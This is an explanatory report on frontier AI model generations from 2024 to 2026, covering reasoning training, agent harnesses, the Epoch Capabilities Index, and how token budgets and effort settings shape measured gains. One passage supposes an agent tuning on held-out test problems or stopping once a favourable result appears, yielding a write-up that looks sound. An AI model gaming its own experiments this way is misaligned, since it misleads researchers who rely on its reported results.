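# Reasoning gains between generations of frontier AI models and whether they carry over to research by AI agents

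## What a model generation, a reasoning gain and a research task are

A large language model is a program that writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of one. Frontier models are the most capable AI models at a given time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build the strongest of them, and every few months each company releases a model that scores higher than its last on tests of mathematics, science and programming. The companies also offer these models for research, where the model searches the literature, writes code, runs experiments and reports a conclusion. Whether higher test scores mean better research is partly an empirical question, but the answer also depends on how one defines a generation, a gain and research.

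### How a reasoning model differs from earlier language models

Until late 2024, frontier models such as OpenAI's GPT-4o began their answers straight away. This hurt their performance on hard problems, because a model does a roughly fixed amount of computation per token, so a ten-token answer allows little computation. Researchers had found that adding "let's think step by step" to a request improved the answer and partly solved this problem. They then trained models to work step by step by default, as the education company DeepLearning.AI recounts in *Thinking Models Solve Bigger Problems* (2025). A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI released the first, o1-preview, on 12 September 2024.

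The training method is reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and an algorithm adjusts it to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Scoring by hand would be too slow, so developers started with verifiable tasks, whose results a program can check, such as mathematics problems with known answers, science questions, and code that must pass tests.

Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in a survey of reasoning in agents, describe a widely used version called Group Relative Policy Optimization, which compares several attempts at the same problem. If the model writes eight solutions and two are right, with a reward of 1 for right and 0 for wrong, the average reward is 0.25. Each success is 0.75 above that average and each failure is 0.25 below it, so the algorithm makes the text of the successes somewhat more likely and the text of the failures somewhat less likely. Nobody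 has to show the model how to reason. But the model learns nothing from a problem it always solves or never solves, because every attempt gets the same reward. The method also needs a way to check each attempt, which is available for mathematics answers but mostly not for judgements about whether an experiment was worth running.

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported large early gains. On the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong American high-school students, GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems and o1 solved 74%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard questions in physics, chemistry and biology, accuracy rose from 51% to 77%, which was higher than the score of the PhD-holding experts OpenAI had recruited. OpenAI added that this did not mean o1 was more capable than a PhD in all respects.

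Accuracy also rose with inference compute, the computation a model uses while working on a task. OpenAI's o1 solved 74% of AIME problems with one attempt each, 83% when OpenAI took the most common answer among 64 attempts, and 93% when a learned scoring function picked from 1,000 attempts. Such gains can take many more tokens. *Thinking Models Solve Bigger Problems* reports that Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored 55 on a combined index using 7.4 million tokens with reasoning switched off, and 71 using 160 million with it on. A model's score therefore depends on how much inference compute it uses.

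### What a harness adds

A reasoning model on its own still only writes text. To turn it into an agent, developers wrap it in a harness: software that gives it tools, memory and instructions, carries out the actions it asks for, and feeds the results back before it chooses its next step. Liu and colleagues express an agent's behaviour at each step as a product of two probabilities:

P(thought, action | history) = P(thought | history) × P(action | history, thought)

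The history contains the request, the earlier thoughts and actions, and the tool outputs. Answering an exam question is the special case with one step, where the only action is to submit the answer.

Over hundreds of steps, the history can grow longer than the model can read at once, so much of a harness is code for managing that history. The harness that OpenAI rents out to programmers keeps sessions alive, shortens old history, recovers from failures and provides a sandbox, an isolated computer where the agent can run code. Anthropic's harness saves any tool result longer than 100,000 characters to a file and gives the model a preview and the file's location.

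Tools and harnesses affect results, and comparisons between generations of agents often involve different harnesses as well as different models. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 17.7% with tools on a hard test spanning 100 subjects, more than three points above its score without them. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it also updated its Codex harness, so the 1.9-times speed-up it reported for computer use combines the two changes.

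### Generations and their version numbers

In this report, a generation is a release that replaces an earlier model of the same line or tier. The line or tier matters because each company sells several lines at once. Anthropic's Opus and Fable are separate lines, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 as three models of different sizes and prices.

The table lists the main releases, with dates from Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) and Google's Gemini release notes (2026). The o1-preview date comes from OpenAI's announcement. The OpenAI column runs to 5 November 2026, the Anthropic column to 9 November and the Google column to 13 October. Some dates are for previews, and the table omits most small or special-purpose models.

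| Period | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | o1-preview (12 Sep), o1 (17 Dec) | | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (19 Dec) |
| Jan–Jun 2025 | o3 (16 Apr) | Claude Sonnet 3.7 (24 Feb), Opus 4 (22 May) | Gemini 2.5 Pro (25 Mar) |
| Jul–Dec 2025 | GPT-5 (7 Aug), GPT-5.1 (13 Nov), GPT-5.2 (11 Dec) | Opus 4.1 (5 Aug), Sonnet 4.5 (29 Sep), Opus 4.5 (24 Nov) | Gemini 3 Pro (18 Nov) |
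| Jan–Jun 2026 | GPT-5.4 (5 Mar), GPT-5.5 (24 Apr) | Opus 4.6 (5 Feb), Opus 4.7 (16 Apr), Opus 4.8 (28 May), Fable 5 (9 Jun) | Gemini 3.1 Pro (19 Feb), Gemini 3.5 Flash (19 May) |
| Jul–Nov 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol (9 Jul), GPT-6 Astra (3 Sep), GPT-6.1 Sol (29 Sep) | Opus 5 (24 Jul), Fable 5.1 (1 Sep), Opus 5.5 (22 Sep), Fable 5.2 (9 Nov) | Gemini 3.8 Flash (2 Sep), Gemini 4 Argon (13 Oct) |

Google has since added Gemini 4 Neon. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026) list it on 23 November as an option in one of the company's coding tools. Secondary sources sometimes give other dates. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (Kaliaperumal, 2026), for example, dates Claude Fable 5 to 1 July, the day Anthropic restored access after an interruption.

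Version numbers are a poor guide to how much a model improved over the previous one. Anthropic described Opus 4.1 as an incremental update and Opus 5 as a "step-change improvement" over Opus 4.8. Fable 5.2 came out ten weeks after Fable 5.1, yet Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that the score on the Remote Labor Index, a test built from real freelance projects, rose from 17.9% to 41.3%. Version numbers also can't be compared across model lines. Anthropic's *Newsroom* puts Opus 5.5 level with Fable 5.1 on most work.

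### Three ways to state the same gain

Most such figures come from benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks with a fixed scoring rule. Suppose one release raises a score from 90% to 95% and another raises a score from 40% to 60%. Which is the bigger gain? Write p for the old score and q for the new one, as fractions. There are three common measures:

- Percentage points: 100 × (q − p).
- Share of remaining errors removed: (q − p) / (1 − p).
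- Change in log-odds: ln[q / (1 − q)] − ln[p / (1 − p)]. The odds are successes divided by failures, so 90% means odds of 9 to 1.

In percentage points, the rise from 40% to 60% is four times as large as the rise from 90% to 95% (20 points against 5). It is smaller when measured by the share of errors removed, because it removes a third of them (from 60 to 40 per hundred tasks), while the rise from 90% to 95% removes half (from 10 to 5). In log-odds the two rises are nearly equal, at 0.81 and 0.75, because the first multiplies the odds by 2.25 and the second by 2.11. Here are the same calculations for some published scores.

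| Change | Points | Errors removed | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% to 95% | 5 | 50% | 0.75 |
| 40% to 60% | 20 | 33% | 0.81 |
| AIME 2024, GPT-4o to o1: 12% to 74% | 62 | 70% | 3.04 |
| Remote Labor Index, Fable 5.1 to 5.2: 17.9% to 41.3% | 23.4 | 29% | 1.17 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science (scientific work by agents), same models: 52.6% to 74.6% | 22.0 | 46% | 0.97 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions, with tools), same models: 65.6% to 74.2% | 8.6 | 25% | 0.41 |

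The gain in percentage points shows users how many more of these tasks will succeed. The share of errors removed matters most to someone who has to find and repair each failure. Log-odds suit comparisons between tests of different difficulty. In the simplest statistical model of test-taking, the log-odds of a right answer equal the test-taker's ability minus the question's difficulty, so a given rise in ability adds the same amount to the log-odds on every question. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts models on a single scale fitted to many benchmarks, builds on this idea.

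Kaliaperumal uses log-odds to summarise SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults that a model must repair, and estimates that the odds of success grew about 5.8-fold a year from October 2024 to July 2026. At that rate a model line that starts at 50% reaches 85% after one year and 97% after two. The points gained shrink from 35 to 12 while the growth in odds stays constant. (The fit mixes companies' own scores with independent ones, so 5.8 is a rough figure.)

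Every measure becomes unreliable when scores are near the top. On a test of 100 questions, one more correct answer, from 98 to 99, halves the errors and roughly doubles the odds. A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so high that it no longer separates them. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, became saturated as scores rose from 44% for GPT-3 in 2020 to 92% for o1 in 2024, above the estimated level of human experts.

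### A research task from start to finish

An agentic research task is one in which an agent must search, plan, run experiments or analyses, and draw conclusions over many steps. An experiment reported by Kaliaperumal is a convenient example because it is small enough to give to an agent and has all the usual parts. It tests whether a small language model gets more school mathematics problems right if it answers each one four times and the most common answer is used.

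The agent would first have to find suitable material. Kaliaperumal used GSM8K, a public set with 1,319 test problems, kept 16 for trials and drew 100 others for the final measurement before any tuning began. The agent would then have to choose a configuration. Kaliaperumal compared three wordings of the request, two settings for the randomness of the answers and two model sizes on the trial problems, then wrote the best configuration into a file and froze it. Finally, Kaliaperumal ran it once on the 100 problems.

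A single answer per problem got 58 right and the four-way vote got 62. A significance test gave p = 0.48, meaning that if voting made no difference, a gap at least this large would still turn up about half the time. Kaliaperumal therefore claimed no gain. For 79 of the problems, at least one of the four attempts was correct, so the small model could often produce the right answer, but the vote did not always select it. A second way of choosing among the attempts, which Kaliaperumal had also fixed in advance, got 62 right as well. After seeing these results, Kaliaperumal added an analysis, labelled as exploratory, of whether signs such as the level of agreement among the attempts show which votes to trust. Of the 50 votes that a simple statistical model rated most likely to be right, 47 were.

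Each of the 100 problems is an exam question that states everything the solver needs and has one answer, which can be checked against a key. The experiment that uses these problems has no such key, so if the agent had tuned its wording on the final 100 problems, or stopped once it saw that 62 was higher than 58, no error message would have appeared and the write-up would have looked much the same. Part of the work also comes before the first step, when the researcher chooses which questions and experiments are worth pursuing, a skill called research taste.

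The length of a task also affects how often an agent completes it. If a task has 20 steps and an agent gets each right 95% of the time, independently, it completes the task 36% of the time. At 99% per step, it completes the task 82% of the time, so a small gain on single steps could become a large gain on long tasks. Real agents can do better than this calculation predicts because they notice and repair some mistakes, or worse because other mistakes ruin all the later steps. Researchers measure the effect of length directly with the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, at which a model is predicted to succeed at a stated rate.

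### Three meanings of transfer

Transfer is improvement on one kind of task that comes with, or is caused by, improvement on another. People who say reasoning gains transfer to research may be making any of three claims.

The weakest claim is that models that do better on reasoning tests also do better on agentic ones. A table of many models' scores on many benchmarks is enough to check it. The pattern is common but has exceptions. Kaliaperumal compared GPT-5.6 Luna, OpenAI's budget model, with the older flagship GPT-5.5 on OpenAI's published scores and found Luna ahead on 7 of 10 tests of agentic and professional work, though it trailed on GPQA and advanced mathematics. Even a perfect correlation would not establish the cause, since a company that trains its next model on both mathematics and agent tasks will see both scores rise.

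A stronger claim is that training on one kind of task causes gains on another. To test this, researchers would need to train one of two copies of a model further on mathematics alone, then compare both copies on research tasks that neither has seen, using the same harness and token budget. Commercial releases can't replace this experiment because developers change the data, the training tasks and often the model's size all at once. Opus 5's results, for example, are hard to interpret. It scored 30.2% on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3, where the previous record was 7.8%, but only tied with two other models on Witness, an independent set of puzzles. Kaliaperumal considers this consistent with training on puzzles similar to ARC-AGI-3. That explanation is plausible, but only a controlled comparison could establish it.

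The claim that matters most in practice is that better models speed up real research. The usual measure is uplift, the factor by which AI assistance raises a person's or team's speed or output. Uplift can be small even when an agent is very good at its part of the job. If writing code takes 40% of a project's time and an agent reduces that to nothing, the project finishes at most 1.67 times as fast, because waiting for experiments, deciding what to do next and checking results still take the other 60%. Measuring uplift requires observing researchers at work with and without AI assistance, preferably assigned at random. Benchmark scores cannot replace these observations because a benchmark's designers have already chosen the question and removed most of the waiting.

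## Combined benchmark scores across generations

Few benchmarks can compare models that are several generations apart. GPT-2 and its predecessor would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, even though GPT-2 was much more capable. OpenAI's o1 and o3 would both get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning. Testers also don't run every model on every benchmark, so an old model and a new one often have no test in common. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which deals with both problems by placing models and benchmarks on one scale. The index's method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025).

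### How the index links models that share no test

Each model has a capability, C. Each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a slope, a. The expected score is a logistic function of the gap between capability and difficulty:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability (C) equals a benchmark's difficulty (D) should score 50%. The log-odds of a model's score are a × (C − D), which is the simplest model of test-taking with a slope (a) added.

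Epoch AI infers C, D and a from the scores because they can't be observed directly. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose two tests both have a slope of 0.15. An old model scores 50% on test X and a middle model scores 82%, so the middle model is ten points above the old one. The middle model scores 18% on a harder test, Y, so Y's difficulty is ten points above the middle model's capability. A new model then scores 50% on Y, so it is ten points above the middle model and twenty above the old one, although the old and new models never took the same test.

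The formula also predicts that the new model would score about 95% on test X. A model ten index points higher would score about 99%. Ten index points therefore raise a score by 32 percentage points in the middle of a test's range, but by fewer than four near the top. Going from 98% to 99% takes almost five index points. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, where a benchmark separates models better.

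Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairs. Real scores are noisy, so a program adjusted every C, D and a together until the predicted scores came as close as possible to the actual ones. The current version, which Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes, uses a Bayesian fit, which produces a range of plausible values for each model. Epoch AI publishes the mean with a 90% interval. The fitted slopes vary a lot. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning problems, and the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI have the same difficulty (145.4), but a model needs about 35 more points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, compared with 13 on ARC-AGI.

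Only the gaps between C and D matter, so adding 100 to every capability and difficulty would change no prediction. Neither would doubling them all and halving the slopes. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, to 130 and GPT-5, released in August 2025, to 150. Their scores therefore have no margin of error, and every other model's interval describes its position relative to them.

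Each new batch of data also changes old scores a little, because Epoch AI refits everything at once. Gemini 3 Pro was two points ahead of GPT-5.2 in its analysis of data up to December 2025, but GPT-5.2 is slightly ahead in the September 2026 scores. A difference of a point or two between models means very little.

### The pace since 2022

Epoch AI has published two estimates of how fast the best score rises. For the first, it took 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025, kept the 17 that set a record on release, and fitted two connected straight lines to the records. The best fit had the lines meeting on 8 April 2024. The record rose by about 8 points a year before that date and about 15 a year after it. Resampling the data gave 90% intervals of 6 to 11 for the earlier pace, 13 to 18 for the later one, and 1.3 to 3.1 for the ratio of the later pace to the earlier.

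The second estimate sorts models by type instead of by date. Using scores from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI fitted one line to the 13 reasoning models that set a record and another to the 10 record-setting models without reasoning training, which run from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Scores rose 14 points a year among the reasoning models and 6 points a year among the others. On a test with a slope of 0.15, a developer whose models score 50% would reach 89% after a year at the faster pace and 71% after a year at the slower pace.

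The two estimates agree about the current pace but appear to disagree about when it began. The April 2024 breakpoint is five months before OpenAI released o1-preview, and even the latest date in the resampled analysis, 19 August 2024, is before the release. This is probably because one estimate uses connected lines and the other uses separate ones. Epoch AI's two separate lines don't have to meet, and the reasoning line starts almost five points above the other in September 2024. If both are extended backwards, they cross in about February 2024. Connected lines can't show a sudden jump, so they have to bend before it happens. The early breakpoint is therefore weak evidence that something other than reasoning training started the acceleration.

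### Frontier scores in 2026

The table compares the main 2026 scores with the line for reasoning models. The last column gives the range in which Epoch AI expected, with 90% probability, the next record-setting model to score. Epoch AI fitted the line to models released up to June 2026, so the later rows compare new scores with an extrapolation.

| Model | Release in 2026 | ECI (90% interval) | Trend on that date | Expected range |
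|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March | 158.6 (156.1–161.2) | 158.2 | 155.4–162.6 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April | 161.7 (159.0–164.9) | 160.1 | 157.2–164.8 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June | 162.5 (159.3–165.8) | 162.0 | 158.9–166.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 July | 161.1 (158.7–164.4) | 163.1 | 160.0–168.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | 161.6 (158.9–164.7) | 163.7 | 160.5–168.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | 166 | 165.3 | 162.0–170.8 |
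| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September | 167 | 166.0 | 162.7–171.7 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November | 174 | 168.2 | 164.6–174.3 |

Until late September, each of these models was within about two points of the trend line, which is less than the uncertainty in its score. GPT-6.2 Astra is almost six points above the line, or about five months ahead of the trend, and at the top of the expected range. It gained eight points on GPT-6 Astra in eleven weeks, compared with the three expected from the trend. If its margin of error is similar to Fable 5's, about three points either way, the whole interval lies above the trend line.

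Refitting could account for a small part of this. GPT-5.6 Sol has moved from 161 to 162 since September, and the current figure for Fable 5 is 161, but shifts of that size don't explain a six-point gap. GPT-6.2 Astra also made a clear gain on a second combined index, the Intelligence Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, where it scored five points more than GPT-6 Astra and came second to Claude Fable 5.2 (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). The two indexes use different units, so those five points can't be compared with eight on the ECI. One model at the edge of a 90% range is still only a hint of a faster trend, because about one model in twenty should land above the range even if nothing has changed.

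### How much computation reasoning training was worth

In 2025, Epoch AI tried to separate the effect of reasoning training from other changes between generations. It asked how much more computation OpenAI would have needed to train GPT-4o to match o1 without any reasoning training. This increase is called the compute-equivalent gain.

Epoch AI took older OpenAI models whose training computation is roughly known and fitted a curve relating that computation to their scores on a benchmark. It then used the curve to estimate how much computation would match o1's score, and divided that by GPT-4o's training computation. The result was about 9 on GPQA Diamond. Across three mathematics and science benchmarks and several pairs of models, the estimates ranged from 1 to 100, with a central value of about 10. The actual increase in training computation was probably under 20%.

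Claude 3.7 Sonnet can answer with or without extended thinking, so Epoch AI could use Anthropic's models to separate the effect of reasoning training from that of longer thinking. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet is Claude 3.5 Sonnet plus reasoning training, as Epoch AI assumed, the two contributed about equally. Because the two effects multiply, equal shares of a tenfold gain would be a little over threefold each.

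These numbers are rough because Epoch AI had few models to fit, had to guess which ordinary model each reasoning model came from, and ignored other improvements in training methods. The gain also depends on how long the model is allowed to think. Extended thinking made Claude 3.7 Sonnet's output 10 to 20 times longer. Like these estimates, the ECI doesn't adjust for this. It ignores speed and price, so a higher score counts in full even if the model reached it by writing many more tokens.

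The benefit also varied by benchmark. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its largest thinking budget, the compute-equivalent gain was four times as large on a mock version of the AIME mathematics competition as on GPQA Diamond. Epoch AI then compared reasoning and ordinary models on every benchmark for which it had suitable pairs. Reasoning models scored essentially no better on about a tenth of the benchmarks and more than five percentage points higher on most of the rest. They had little advantage on GeoBench, where a model guesses the location of a photograph, or on a test of creative fiction.

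Epoch AI thought the gains were broadly explained by ease of checking, which reinforcement learning depends on, but could not use this to predict the gain on a given test. The explanation also doesn't cover every case, since reasoning models did better on a test of physical intuition from images and on AidanBench, which asks for many different answers to open-ended questions. Epoch AI's sample was also biased because benchmark designers prefer closed questions with checkable answers, so the number of benchmarks that improved overstates how widely the benefit would spread across real work.

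### Testing the claim of acceleration

A line with a bend will often fit a short series better than a straight line, so a better fit by itself is weak evidence of acceleration. When Ho and colleagues simulated histories with no acceleration, their method still detected acceleration 38% of the time on average. They recommend using the method to prompt further investigation.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) used a stricter test. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the data up to a given date, used them to predict the scores of models released over the following months, and repeated this for later dates. Epoch AI applied the test to the ECI, an index of mathematics benchmarks, an index built from WeirdML, and the time horizons measured by METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI models. For three of the four, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models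 gave the best predictions, with the reasoning line two to three times as steep. Several other accelerating curves did almost as well, so the exact pace remains uncertain.

WeirdML was the exception, as a single straight line predicted its scores best. The test gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers have not trained models for these conditions. Epoch AI also had only a year of WeirdML scores from before reasoning models, which may be too little to show a change in slope.

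The three measures that did accelerate are concentrated in mathematics and programming, where results are easy to check and developers have worked hardest. Epoch AI accepts that the speed-up may be smaller in other fields. Few benchmarks in those fields could settle the matter, because they would need to be hard enough for current models and easy enough for those of 2023. The ECI's early scores are also uncertain. GPT-4's 90% interval runs from 121 to 130, a range equal to a year and a half of progress at the pace of that period.

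Any claim about speed also depends on the units. Epoch AI describes the ECI as linear, so a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150, but this follows from the logistic formula used to calculate it. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* makes the comparison with IQ, where the step from 115 to 130 isn't really the same amount of extra intelligence as the step from 85 to 100. A different but equally reasonable formula could stretch the upper part of the scale and make the 2024 acceleration larger or smaller, though it would hardly change the order of the models. It is therefore much safer to conclude that models improved than that they improved twice as fast, although METR's time horizons, which have their own units, give some support for an acceleration because they also began growing faster in 2024.

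In spring 2026 the argument turned to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced two months after Opus 4.6. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that the model represented about six months of progress on Anthropic's own version of the index. Epoch AI had not published a score, but outside estimates put Mythos at about 161 on Epoch's scale, close to the early April trend value of 159.6 and within the expected range of 157 to 164.

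A reader pointed out under Todd's post that the outside estimate was converted from Anthropic's own figures, so it was not an independent measurement of Mythos. Anthropic had also mistakenly assigned the value of 130 to the October 2024 release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which according to Todd made its numbers too high. The choice of benchmarks may also matter. Todd's best guess is that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agent tasks, while mathematics has more influence on the upper end of Epoch's index.

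If the jump was real, a larger model could explain it. Mythos cost about five times as much as its predecessor, which suggests it was about five times the size. A developer can't repeat such an increase every two months, so the jump would bring later progress forward without changing the long-run pace. Todd thought model size and chance were the most plausible explanations, but did not rule out that the models had begun to learn general skills for long tasks, in which case the faster pace would last.

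Todd proposed watching whether the next one or two big releases were also above the trend. GPT-5.5 Pro was 1.6 points above it, Fable 5 was half a point above, and by July GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 were about two points below. That looks like the old trend continuing, which makes chance or a one-off increase in size more likely explanations. GPT-6.2 Astra has made this less certain since then, and the next few releases should help to answer the question.

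### What one scale can show about transfer

The ECI supports the weakest claim about transfer, that models which do better on reasoning tests also do better on agentic ones. Ho and colleagues used it to predict METR's time horizons, which come mostly from multi-step software tasks carried out by an agent. They fitted a line on about 60% of the models and tested it on the rest. The ECI accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon (an R² of 0.85), compared with a median of 62% for single benchmarks. GPQA Diamond, a science exam with no agentic element, accounted for 75%. SWE-bench Verified, which is much more similar to METR's tasks, predicted less accurately than guessing the average would have, though small samples make any single benchmark's result unreliable.

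Other benchmarks also rank models in similar orders. Epoch AI calculated rank correlations, which equal 1 when two tests put the models in the same order. The median was 0.79 for pairs of benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. But much of this agreement comes from comparing models of very different ages. Almost any test will rank a 2025 model above one from 2019, so the correlation will be high whatever the tests measure. Comparisons between models released within a few months of each other are more informative, and the order of those models changes more often from test to test.

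GPT-6 Astra took the overall lead in September with 166 points, against 164 for Claude Fable 5.1, as Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. It scored a record 170 on mathematics benchmarks alone, but on software engineering benchmarks it scored 164, behind Fable 5.1 at 167. With that 3-point gap, Fable 5.1 would be expected to get about 61% on a coding test with a slope of 0.15 where GPT-6 Astra gets 50%.

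Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found this pattern in most Claude models going back several generations, although the gap in mathematics had narrowed to within a point for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. These subject scores can show a model's relative strengths, but not whether mathematics has improved faster than coding across the field. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that the calculation rescales each subject to match the general index, which removes any such difference.

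Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looked for such patterns with principal component analysis, a method that finds the weighted sums of scores that account for most of the differences between models. The first sum gave positive weight to every benchmark and accounted for about half of the variation. The second was only borderline significant. It separated models that are good at agentic tasks but poor at vision and advanced mathematics from models with the opposite profile. The five models at the agentic end were all Claude models.

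The same article describes two worlds that could produce a dominant general score. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving that ability improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and developers improve all of them because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look nearly the same in both. The Claude pattern is slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models did not become exceptional at mathematics as a result. Developers' heavy spending on specialised training data is somewhat stronger evidence, because a company would have less reason to buy that data if training on one kind of task broadly improved performance on others.

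In the deep world, a model that gains ten points on the general index should also become better at choosing experiments, even if nobody trained it to, whereas in the contingent world that improvement has to come from training on research itself. One way to tell which world we are in would be to test models on something developers have never trained for and see whether the scores still follow the index. However, outsiders don't know what the training data contained, so they can't be sure that any test meets this condition.

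Testing models on real work gives a rough check on how much a high benchmark score guarantees. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's index, met the standard the organisation expects of an employee.

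## How test settings, leaked questions and near-perfect scores distort measured gains

GPT-5.5's measured gain over GPT-5 at web research depends on reasoning effort, a setting that limits how much a model thinks. FutureSearch, a company that builds forecasting and research agents, tested both models on 169 research tasks using a stored copy of the web. At low effort, GPT-5.5 scored 48.7%, 0.9 points below GPT-5's 49.6%. At high effort, it scored 54.0%, 5.9 points above GPT-5's 48.1%.

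### Token budgets

Testers usually stop an agent after a fixed number of tokens or steps to keep costs down. This limit used to matter little because most models got stuck long before they reached it. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the security firm Irregular found that this changed with models released in November 2025. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, agents had up to 50 million tokens for each hacking task, and runs cost about $10 on average. The newer models kept improving at budgets where older ones gained little, and about 8% of the tasks needed more than 10 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points.

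In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested three generations of models from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three from OpenAI (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4) on tasks beyond hacking. All six models ran in the same harness and made ten long attempts at each task. They could submit up to 999 answers per attempt, with credit for the best one. The harness returned each answer's score in half of the attempts and only confirmed that the answer had been saved in the other half.

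| Benchmark | Usual token budget | Tested budget | Average gain beyond the usual budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (12 problems) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (100 questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (86 command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (100 software tasks) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
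| HealthBench Hard (100 medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

Raising the token limit produced large gains in mathematics and on expert questions, where testers normally allow fewer tokens, and tiny gains on the software benchmarks, where they already allow millions. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports a gain of about 25% on the software benchmarks, but this is measured from one million tokens, well below the upper end of the usual range. HealthBench scores barely improved even though testers usually allow few tokens there, so a low limit doesn't always understate what a model can do.

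On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points when models were told whether their answers were right and 8.3 points when they weren't. A scientist with an open question usually can't give an agent this feedback, so the 8.3-point gain is the better guide to gains in research.

Newer generations solved more tasks on all six benchmarks considered here (the five above and a set of hacking tasks). They solved tasks more consistently on five of these, but used fewer tokens on only four. On FrontierMath, Opus 4 and GPT-5 levelled off early, while later models generally kept improving at larger budgets, so a low cap lowers a new model's score more than an old one's. However, newer models gained less when McFadyen and colleagues split the same total budget into ten separate attempts. Counting the best of ten short attempts will therefore tend to show a smaller gap between generations than allowing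 a single long attempt.

Token budgets also affect estimates of how fast models are improving. On AISI's hacking tasks, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the frontier's time horizon at 80% success from about 2 hours to 14 hours. For models released over the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper at the larger budget, which would shorten a doubling time of five months to about three.

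### Reasoning effort and harnesses

Other tests found no such benefit from extra computation. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran agents 21,730 times, using nine models and nine benchmarks in coding, web browsing, science and customer service. For four models, they compared high reasoning effort with low effort or none. In 21 of 36 comparisons, accuracy at high effort was equal or lower. The abstract describes this as higher effort "reducing accuracy in the majority of runs", which overstates the result because the 21 include ties. Thirty-six coin tosses would give at least 21 heads about a fifth of the time, so it is safer to conclude that higher effort made no consistent difference to accuracy.

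FutureSearch's *Anthropic is the only frontier lab where more reasoning helps performance* reached the conclusion in its title in early 2026, when only Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 had gained from more effort. The company's current leaderboard no longer supports it:

| Model | Low effort | High effort | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 49.6% | 48.1% | −1.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 49.8% | 47.9% | −1.9 |
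| Claude Opus 4.5 | 53.7% | 54.8% | +1.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.4% | 55.3% | +3.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50.4% | 54.9% | +4.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.5% | 47.8% | +3.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 48.7% | 54.0% | +5.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.3% | 50.2% | +0.9 |

The first three models date from 2025 and the other five from 2026. All five newer models did better at high effort, although several of the differences are small enough to be noise. FutureSearch's *Higher effort settings in LLMs can reduce accuracy* had suggested that web research depends more on finding good sources than on long deduction, and that models at high effort reconsider good findings and pursue marginal sources. That may be true of GPT-5, but GPT-5.5 improved with higher effort on the same tasks, which suggests that the problem lay with the models and not with web research.

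These results are compatible with McFadyen and colleagues' because the testers varied different things. An effort setting mainly changes how much a model thinks, whereas a larger token budget also lets an agent take more actions and read more results. In Kapoor and colleagues' runs, "high" effort meant 4,096 reasoning tokens for Claude models, while McFadyen and colleagues allowed 16,000 per model call and millions of tokens per attempt.

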